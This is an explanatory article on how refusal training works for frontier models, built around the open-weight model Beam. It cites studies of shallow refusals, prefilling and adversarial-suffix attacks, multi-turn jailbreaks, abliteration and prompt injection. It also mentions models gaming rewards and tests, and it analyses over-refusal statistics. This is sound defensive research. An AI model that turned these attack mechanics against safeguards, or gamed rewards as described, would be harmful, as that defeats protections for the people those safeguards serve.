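# Refusal training pipelines for frontier models and why they give uneven adversarial robustness

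## What refusal training is and what it starts from

Refusal training is the part of a language model's training that makes it decline harmful requests while still answering others. It belongs to post-training, which is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Current assistants turn down most plainly harmful requests when someone asks directly, but people who work at the wording can get many of the same models to answer. Even a model that is excellent at programming can have refusals this brittle, and much of the explanation lies in how developers build it.

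Beam, an open-weight model from the New York company Reflection AI, is a convenient running example because Reflection has published its data mixture, reward rules and test results. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026 and released it on 16 October. The details come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), published that November. Beam has 501 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It uses about 23 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the weights, and Beam's Apache 2.0 licence also lets people modify them.

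Reflection built Beam for programming and for agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Beam is strong for its size but isn't the best open model. The top Chinese models score higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Most of the safety figures are Reflection's own, from a test suite it wrote, though outside firms ran some of the attacks.

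### The text predictor underneath

In pretraining, a neural network predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. About 40% came from web pages, 35% was code, and most of the rest was scientific and technical writing. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives roughly as people have continued similar text.

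If someone asks a base model how to get into another person's email account, the model might continue the text with an answer, since some web pages answer that question. It might just as well continue with a forum reply scolding the asker, more questions in the same style, or the next paragraph of a crime novel. The surrounding text changes how likely each continuation is. The training objective measures only how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't rank refusals above answers. A base model will therefore sometimes refuse, but it won't do so consistently.

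Reflection's team works from a related idea in alignment research, that a model learns many personas during pretraining and post-training selects one of them, the "AI assistant". If that is right, refusing is a trait of that persona, and a prompt that evokes a different one may also evoke different behavior. The idea is more a useful picture than an established mechanism, but the team has acted on it by training Beam specifically to keep its identity as an assistant when users try to talk it out of it.

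So far, developers can only partly keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, and its team describes excluding operational hacking material such as malware source code. It plans to add filters for other individual harms in future models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the finished model still got 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest score among 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field. Building a working weapon takes much more than the knowledge this test measures. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights and affects only whether the model reveals it.

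### Three kinds of training signal

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model writes the answer the assistant should give, and training makes that answer more probable token by token, much as in pretraining. For refusals, the examples include harmful requests paired with a good way of declining them, and harmless requests that look harmful paired with a helpful answer. SFT quickly establishes a format and a tone, and Reflection kept the phase short. The weakness of SFT is that the examples cover only the requests somebody thought to include, and the model has to generalise to everything else.

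Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the observation that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Developers collect these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, an assistant trained long enough will learn to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

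In verified-reward training (RLVR), a program assigns the reward. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against a test suite, and the code passes or fails. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a developer can run a great many because no person has to review them. Reflection ran more than 100 million in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The tests are imperfect, since models do find ways to pass them without solving the task, but they are far more objective than a person's opinion of an answer.

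Reflection's team acknowledges that helpfulness and safety "cannot be easily verified programmatically". A program can check that a sorting function sorts, but it can't check in the same way that an answer about sleeping pills was the right thing to tell the person who asked. Developers therefore use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers, and they check the judge against human labels. Beam's refusals were trained on a judge's opinion of its answers, while its programming was trained on tests that mostly either pass or fail.

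### Two errors that pull against each other

One person asks an assistant, "How do I get into a locked flat? I left my keys inside." Another asks, "How do I get into a locked flat? My neighbour is away until Sunday." The assistant should answer only the first, but a model that reacts to the phrase "get into a locked flat" will treat both requests the same way and get one of them wrong.

A model can answer a harmful request, which is harmful compliance, or decline a harmless or legitimate one, which is over-refusal. Either error is easy to eliminate alone, since a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. If a developer penalises only harmful answers, training will push the model towards declining whatever looks risky, so the training mixture has to include harmless requests too. Antonoglou described a similar problem to Marshall. Reflection penalised Beam for using too many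 tokens, and he warned that a team which applies such a penalty naively gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", because doing nothing is the easiest way to be brief.

The burglar can also send the first message, and the right answer would still be the same, because no training can enable a model to tell from the text alone that the sender is lying. Before training starts, the developer therefore has to decide how to handle such requests by weighing how much the answer would add to what a malicious person could find anyway against how many honest people would be denied it.

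Reflection measured both errors with human-written conversations across 15 categories of harm. Beam declined 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. "Declined" here includes both refusals, which give nothing of what the person asked for, and pivots, which also leave the request unfulfilled but help with a different, safe goal, for instance by pointing to support services. Beam made both errors more often when requests were less clear-cut. It declined 94.7% of the clearly harmful requests, but 83.4% of those that wrapped harmful content in an innocent or ambiguous framing. It complied with 87.7% of the clearly harmless requests, but only 70.8% of the delicate but legitimate ones.

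Those figures probably overstate how unhelpful Beam is in daily use, because the harmless requests in that test are all close to a harmful subject. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Beam refused 2.3% and pivoted on another 1.1%, which is ordinary for an open-weight model. The scoring is also strict about harmful requests, counting an answer as a failure even when it leaves out the dangerous details.

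The trade-off between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones can change with model size. Reflection trained the model that supplies Beam's refusals at two sizes, 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the larger version over-refused 48.7% less often, in relative terms, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. This is one comparison on a preliminary version of the test, but it suggests that over-refusal comes more from failing to tell harmless requests from similar harmful ones than from caution itself, and that a more capable model is better at telling them apart.

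### The average prompt and the worst one

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request that it would refuse if asked plainly. Adversarial robustness is how well refusals hold when someone is searching for such a prompt. Agents face a related danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make the agent that reads it drop its user's task and do something else. In prompt injection, the user is honest and usually the victim.

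All the percentages above are averages over fixed collections of prompts, including Reflection's test, where about half of the conversations are adversarial. A model can look very good on average and still be breakable, because an attacker can retry with little effort and needs only one success. If a model complies once in a hundred attempts, and we assume for simplicity that the attempts are independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may fail whatever the attacker tries, while on others an attacker who learns from each reply will do better than independent attempts would.

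Reflection commissioned Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them, to run an automated attacker against Beam with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, but in most of the scenarios in the other domains, which included hacking, influence operations and general harmful content.

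Rare failures matter more in refusals than in programming. A model that gets 99 out of 100 coding tasks right is excellent, and its user can rerun the one that failed. But if a model refuses 99 out of 100 harmful requests, a patient person will find one that it answers and can then share it with others.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusal trained into the weights is a model-level safeguard. Developers can also add system-level safeguards, such as filters and classifiers that inspect requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. An attacker who gets the model to answer must still get the answer past any classifier that checks answers.

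*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes trained-in refusals from system-level safeguards. CAISI tested closed American models such as GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off to measure capabilities and on to measure resistance to misuse. The trained-in refusals stayed active throughout. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with no added safeguards, because that is how the model would run for anyone who hosts it themselves. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 overtly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks in which it worked as an agent developing software exploits.

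Open-weight models depend on safeguards at the model level mostly because the developer doesn't control the computers they run on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly sell access through an interface, as Forlini explains, so every request passes through the developer's machines, where the developer can filter it. People who download a model run it on hardware they choose, so the developer can supply a filter but cannot make them switch it on. Similarly, Reflection includes a short written policy against prompt injection in Mirror, its software for running Beam as an agent, but anyone who runs Beam in other software has to add such a policy themselves.

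The owner of a copy can remove even the model-level safeguard. CAISI notes that people can strip refusals out of open weights altogether, through abliteration or other techniques, so it treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. One reason an open model's resistance to prompts still matters is that many people will use Beam through a hosted service, either Reflection's own or a partner's such as Baseten's, where they can change the prompt but have no access to the weights. Removing refusals also takes some skill, and running 501 billion parameters takes serious hardware.

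Reflection argues that openness makes models safer over time because more researchers can find the weaknesses and improve the safeguards. That may well be true of the next model, but a copy of Beam downloaded in October keeps the refusals it had then.

To train a frontier model to refuse, a developer first gives it example answers to imitate, then trains it on human preferences and, at length, on tasks that a program can check. Refusals need a judge to reward them. The developer also has to merge the result with the model's programming skill, which Reflection, in the case of Beam, trained in a separate copy of the same starting model. Other models write much of the data for all these stages. Once the model is attacked, the developer has to work out why its refusals failed where they did and train it again on those failures.

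## Writing example answers for the model to imitate

Before anyone can write example answers, the developer has to decide what a good answer is, usually in a written policy. Reflection ranks its principles for Beam in three tiers. The first is safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant. No instruction from the user or the company deploying the model may override these, so a company can't tell Beam to help with a burglary. The second tier is accuracy and following instructions. The third is helpfulness, which includes how thorough and proactive an answer is. Beam follows these helpfulness principles by default until somebody asks for something different, such as shorter answers.

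A policy in prose doesn't adjust any weights, though, so the developer has to turn it into example answers.

### What imitation rewards

Call the prompt $x$ and the reference answer $y$, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. SFT adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over the examples. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next reference token, after reading the prompt and the reference tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. It also means that raising a token's probability from 1% to 10% is worth as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so training pushes hardest on tokens the model did not expect.

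Suppose the prompt is the question about getting into the neighbour's locked flat, and the reference answer begins "I can't help you get into someone else's home." The objective rewards those words in that order. "Sorry, no" would also be a good refusal, but the objective gives it no more credit than a guide to picking locks. Training makes the guide less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. The example also doesn't show what made refusal right, which could be the neighbour's absence or just the words "locked flat".

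SFT also never trains the model to continue from a bad start, because the training program always supplies the correct earlier tokens. This omission matters a great deal because in use, the model continues from its own tokens or an attacker's, and the objective doesn't determine what it should do if the first few are wrong.

### Choosing the requests

Reflection's safety examples cover every harm area in its policy and include direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and harmless requests that look harmful. The direct requests teach the model to refuse. A model trained only on these might not recognise the same request inside a story, in a cipher, or a few turns into a friendly conversation, so the jailbreak examples pair disguised requests with refusals too.

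The harmless look-alikes are meant to limit over-refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, give the example "How to kill a Python program?", an ordinary question about stopping software. Reflection found prompts of all these kinds partly by attacking successive versions of its own model and keeping the ones that worked.

### Answering with the policy in view

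A person or a model still has to write the example answers. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI argued that earlier safety training had used the policy badly, because developers consulted it to label answers as good or bad and then trained on the labels. The model therefore had to infer the policy from many examples.

OpenAI used an alternative method for its o-series reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It started with a model trained only to be helpful. For each safety prompt, OpenAI put the relevant part of its policy into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The model then used that text to write its reasoning and answer, so no person had to write any of the answers. A reward model that was also given the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts, fine-tuned the model on the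 remaining reasoning and answers, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The important step is deleting the policy from the prompt before fine-tuning. The answers are sampled from $\pi(y \mid \text{policy}, x)$, and SFT then raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the policy stayed in the prompt, the model would mostly get better at following a document it is given. Without the policy in the prompt, the model has to learn whatever the policy contributed to the answers.

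Reflection followed the same outline for Beam and added a rewrite. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. A model receives the safety policy and a request, and samples several candidate traces, each made of reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge discards the candidates that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. A separate model rewrites the reasoning in the remaining traces, so that it reads as general deliberation about safety and not as a recitation of the policy.
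4. Reflection removes the policy from the system prompt and trains on the result.

OpenAI, by contrast, wanted the reasoning to refer to its policy. Reflection's rewrite plausibly helps by keeping the model from learning to quote a document that isn't in its context. The judge checks only the outcome, so a trace with muddled reasoning but the right answer can still reach the rewriting step.

In multi-turn conversations, Reflection modifies and trains on only the last turn. The earlier turns can then contain harmful answers, as they would after a successful attack, and the model is trained to refuse from that point. This partly fills the gap in the SFT objective, at least between turns.

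OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, its first model trained this way, did better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also a reasoning model and had reinforcement learning in addition to the example answers, so the comparison can't show how much the example answers contributed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the underlying base model. That would make sense if fine-tuning makes the base model's other continuations less likely without removing them.

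### How little of the mixture is about safety

The table shows the SFT data for the copy of Beam that learned to refuse, which is separate from the programming copy. The last column is the share of tokens divided by the share of traces, which gives the average trace length relative to the average for the whole mixture.

| SFT data | Share of traces | Share of tokens | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
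| Shared with the programming copy | 57.96% | 56.18% | 0.97 |
| Collaboration with users and tool use | 17.33% | 9.99% | 0.58 |
| Conversations of several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% | 1.62 |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% | 2.26 |
| Following instructions over several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% | 0.18 |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% | 0.11 |
| Knowing when to abstain | 0.91% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
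| Model identity | 0.48% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Safety accounts for 1.62% of the traces but only 0.18% of the tokens, so the average safety trace is about a ninth as long as the average trace overall. This is expected, since refusals are short and the questions about long documents come with inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens.

The weight of safety data in training depends on how the training program averages the loss. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, safety data gets about 0.18% of the weight. If it averages within each trace first and then across traces, safety data gets 1.62%, nine times as much. These figures are approximate because token counts can also include prompts, which SFT usually leaves out of the loss.

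Beam's refusals aren't necessarily weak, despite these two numbers. A token changes the weights more when the model predicts it badly, and many tokens in a long coding trace are easy to predict. Refusals also resemble one another, so their small effects on the weights tend to add up. In the experiments described below, researchers changed refusals dramatically with a few hundred examples. Some of the other data also help, since Reflection designed the multi-turn conversations to teach safe answers as well as helpful ones. And SFT only has to get refusals started, because reinforcement learning trains them further. I am more worried that the examples, however many there are, may all teach the same narrow behavior.

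### Refusals a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight assistant from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from pretraining that text that starts with an apology usually goes on to decline.

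Fine-tuning can therefore get nearly all of the benefit by making an apology likely and leaving everything after it alone. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$. Its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is one. Such a model never gives the harmful answer to a plain request, but always gives it if something else supplies the first token.

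Real models show a less extreme version of this pattern. Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than later on. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker supplies the start of the answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time after five harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time after forty.

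The same weakness helps explain why adversarial suffixes work and why repeated sampling with different randomness settings can get past a refusal. Adversarial suffixes are strings, found by automated search, that make a compliant opening more likely.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem partly to the example answers. People don't naturally write an answer that begins to comply and then refuses, so SFT data hardly ever contain one. Yuan and colleagues call the result a refusal position bias. On 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced refusal words within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

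The model's internal activations may still reflect that an answer has become harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. So at least some of the information needed to stop is available, but the model hasn't learned to act on it.

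Shallow refusals are also easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. In the same kind of attack, a modified training objective that restricted changes to the first five tokens held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use that objective, but it doesn't protect models whose weights are open.

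### Training a model to stop partway

The most direct remedy is to write the unnatural examples. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The value of $k$ was zero half the time and from 1 to 100 otherwise. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers, to preserve the rest of its behavior.

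After this training, the success rate of the five-token prefilling attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the forty-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes on one set of requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This is a large gain for so little data, although the training helped most against the attack that most resembles its examples.

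Yuan and colleagues went further with decoupled refusal training (DeRTa). Writing $r$ for the refusal, DeRTa minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after a random length of harmful text, as before. The sum uses a single example to train the model to say "sorry" at every token position in the harmful answer. The harmful tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to produce them.

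With 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples, DeRTa cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8% on Llama-3-70B, and from 79.1% to 8.7% on Mistral's 8×7B model. Helpfulness scores barely changed. Most of the protection against attacks unlike the training data comes from the sum. After ordinary safety tuning, an attack that hides the request in a code-completion task succeeded 86.0% of the time. Adding only the harmful prefixes raised that rate to 88.0%, adding only the sum lowered it to 28.0%, and adding both lowered it to 21.5%.

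A model that refuses halfway through an answer may already have given harmful information. Yuan and colleagues checked this by counting any harmful step as a failure. The average failure rate on Llama-3-70B rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so most of the refusals evidently came before the harmful part.

Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. Llama-3-70B's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such prompts to the training data brought it down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose to 13.2%. This is good evidence for including look-alikes, but the researchers took the 200 prompts from XSTest and measured over-refusal on the rest, so the improvement may be smaller on less similar requests.

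Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, kept the refusal after a harmful prefix and paired it with a term that makes the harmful answer itself less likely:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the second term reacts. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely, but its effect fades as the answer's probability falls below its starting value. This avoids the damage that training can do if it pushes the probability down without limit. The method is called DOOR. A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot".

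They compared both with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and rewards the model for widening the gap in likelihood between them. A model can widen that gap by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal much more likely. On Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time before training. The rate was 21.0% after DPO, 7.1% after SFT with harmful prefixes, 5.5% after DOOR and 3.4% after W-DOOR. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 30.7% to 9.3% with either version of DOOR.

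These methods only slightly reduce the success rate of attacks spread over several turns, which on Llama-3-8B was 52.1% before training, 48.9% after DOOR and 44.7% after W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is a lack of long conversations in the training data, and DeRTa's data were also single-turn. Representation rerouting, a different defence that alters the model's internal activations, lowered the multi-turn rate to 21.3%, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 33.8% of the time. The ability to stop partway through an answer seems partly separate from the ability to notice where a conversation is heading.

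The order of the examples can also affect depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Training in stages gave about three times the total suppression of standard DPO across three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

### Three fine-tuning methods on three models

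Most of these experiments focus on a method's results more than its internal effects. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem examined both in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026). They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, each separately with plain SFT, with SFT on examples that include reasoning about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO, another method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The two SFT methods used the same 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.

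In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and the second is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
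| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Plain SFT stopped only a modest share of the jailbreaks and caused the most over-refusal on every model, perhaps because the ordinary prompts in the mixture didn't resemble harmful ones. Reasoning helped much more with over-refusal than with these jailbreaks. It did help on a second, smaller set of attacks, where the success rate on Llama fell from 34.3% with plain SFT to 6.7% with reasoning.

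ORPO had the lowest attack success everywhere, but some of its advantage may come from the data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, built from the safety dataset.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers computed a "refusal direction" for each one, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning. Training on reasoning seems to produce refusals by a somewhat different mechanism.

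They also swapped activations between runs to find which components cause a refusal. In Llama after plain SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which moves information between tokens, and this head worked against refusing. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several such blocks. Qwen relied mainly on feed-forward blocks after every kind of training, so the components that cause a refusal depend on the original model as well as the training method.

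Nguyen and colleagues wanted safety training to have three properties, and found no method that achieved all of them together:

- **Distributed refusal.** Refusal should not depend on a few components that an attacker could disable.
- **Separation from capability.** Pushing the model towards safety should not make it worse at other things. When the researchers pushed Llama's activations along the refusal direction, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero after plain SFT, and it also collapsed after the other two methods. Gemma's scores held steady under all three.
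- **Local correction.** A developer should be able to fix a safety failure with a small edit. Adjusting single attention heads failed on both Llama and Gemma. In Gemma after plain SFT, the other heads apparently made up for the change.

The researchers call this a trilemma, which is probably too strong a word for results from nine trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The Llama and Gemma results suggest that separation from capability depends at least as much on the base model as on the fine-tuning. The study didn't combine reasoning with preference pairs, and it left out reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which developers of frontier models use heavily. The measurements are also slightly noisy, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model.

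## Learning from human preferences

SFT gives no credit to a good refusal if its wording differs from the reference answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by scoring whatever answer the model produces, with scores derived from people's choices between answers.

### From choices to a score

The developer first samples two answers to the same prompt, usually from the model that SFT produced, and asks a person which is better. For the question about the neighbour's flat, one answer might decline and the other might explain how to open the lock. After collecting tens of thousands of choices, the developer trains a reward model to predict them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

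The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns scores into predicted choices. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

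The reward model predicts which of two answers a person will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so no particular score means "safe". If both answers explain how to open a lock, the person still has to pick one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

The developer then trains the language model to maximise

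$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where the model $\pi_\theta$ writes the answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its size. Without it, the model could move towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the scores mean little, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), though many developers now use a cheaper relative, group-relative policy optimisation.

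The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that before training a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and refuses otherwise, the refusal scores 2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training raises the odds of refusing by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, so the harmful answer comes up about once in 490 attempts. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a one in three chance of getting it. A larger gap or a smaller $\beta$ makes the harmful answer rarer, but its probability never reaches zero.

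DPO rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the model's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap, which leaves each answer with an implied score of

$$u(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The developer can then minimise $-\log \sigma\big(u(x, y_w) - u(x, y_l)\big)$ directly on the recorded pairs. This needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update puts the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with greater stability and much simpler code. But developers usually collect the pairs beforehand, so the pairs don't cover mistakes that the model begins to make during training.

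### Two projects from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning for general assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare. The researchers trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

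InstructGPT wasn't trained to refuse. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user because the researchers had left the difficult decisions about refusals to later work. The model therefore followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

A month later, Anthropic published a version that included refusals, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Models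 trained on both sets were still very helpful, and they were much harder to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on helpfulness alone.

Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001. Since the divergence usually stayed below 100, the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and a difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected they could have dropped the penalty. They relied more on collecting new comparisons every week from the latest models.

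By 2026, researchers and developers use other methods alongside these. Small-scale research on refusals often uses DPO or a related method such as ORPO, and developers combine reward models with judges. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a reward model's helpfulness score and a judge's score that discourages refusals. Developers also use RLVR, as in Beam's training.

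### Helpfulness against safety

A single reward has to reflect both how useful an answer is and how dangerous it is. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. This is a clear sign that the two conflict, since a model that had learned nothing about the other quality would score around 50%. Training on a mixture of the two largely solved the problem for the reward model, especially at larger sizes.

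The conflict can return when the language model trains against the mixture. In an early version of Anthropic's assistant, scores on harmlessness prompts rose to the very top of the range in the human data, while scores on helpfulness prompts stayed in the ordinary range. The combined score alone would not have shown this difference.

Meta collected more than a million human preference comparisons for the Llama 2 assistants and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) reports each model's accuracy on both kinds of comparison. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model matched human preferences 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly more accurate, at 64.5% to 62.8%. The helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, so this is an imperfect test of whether one model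 can score both.

A comparison may also convey little about safety. In Meta's safety data, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked workers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, as well as to rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. A positive cost is supposed to mean that an answer is unsafe. The language model then learns to

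$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0,$$

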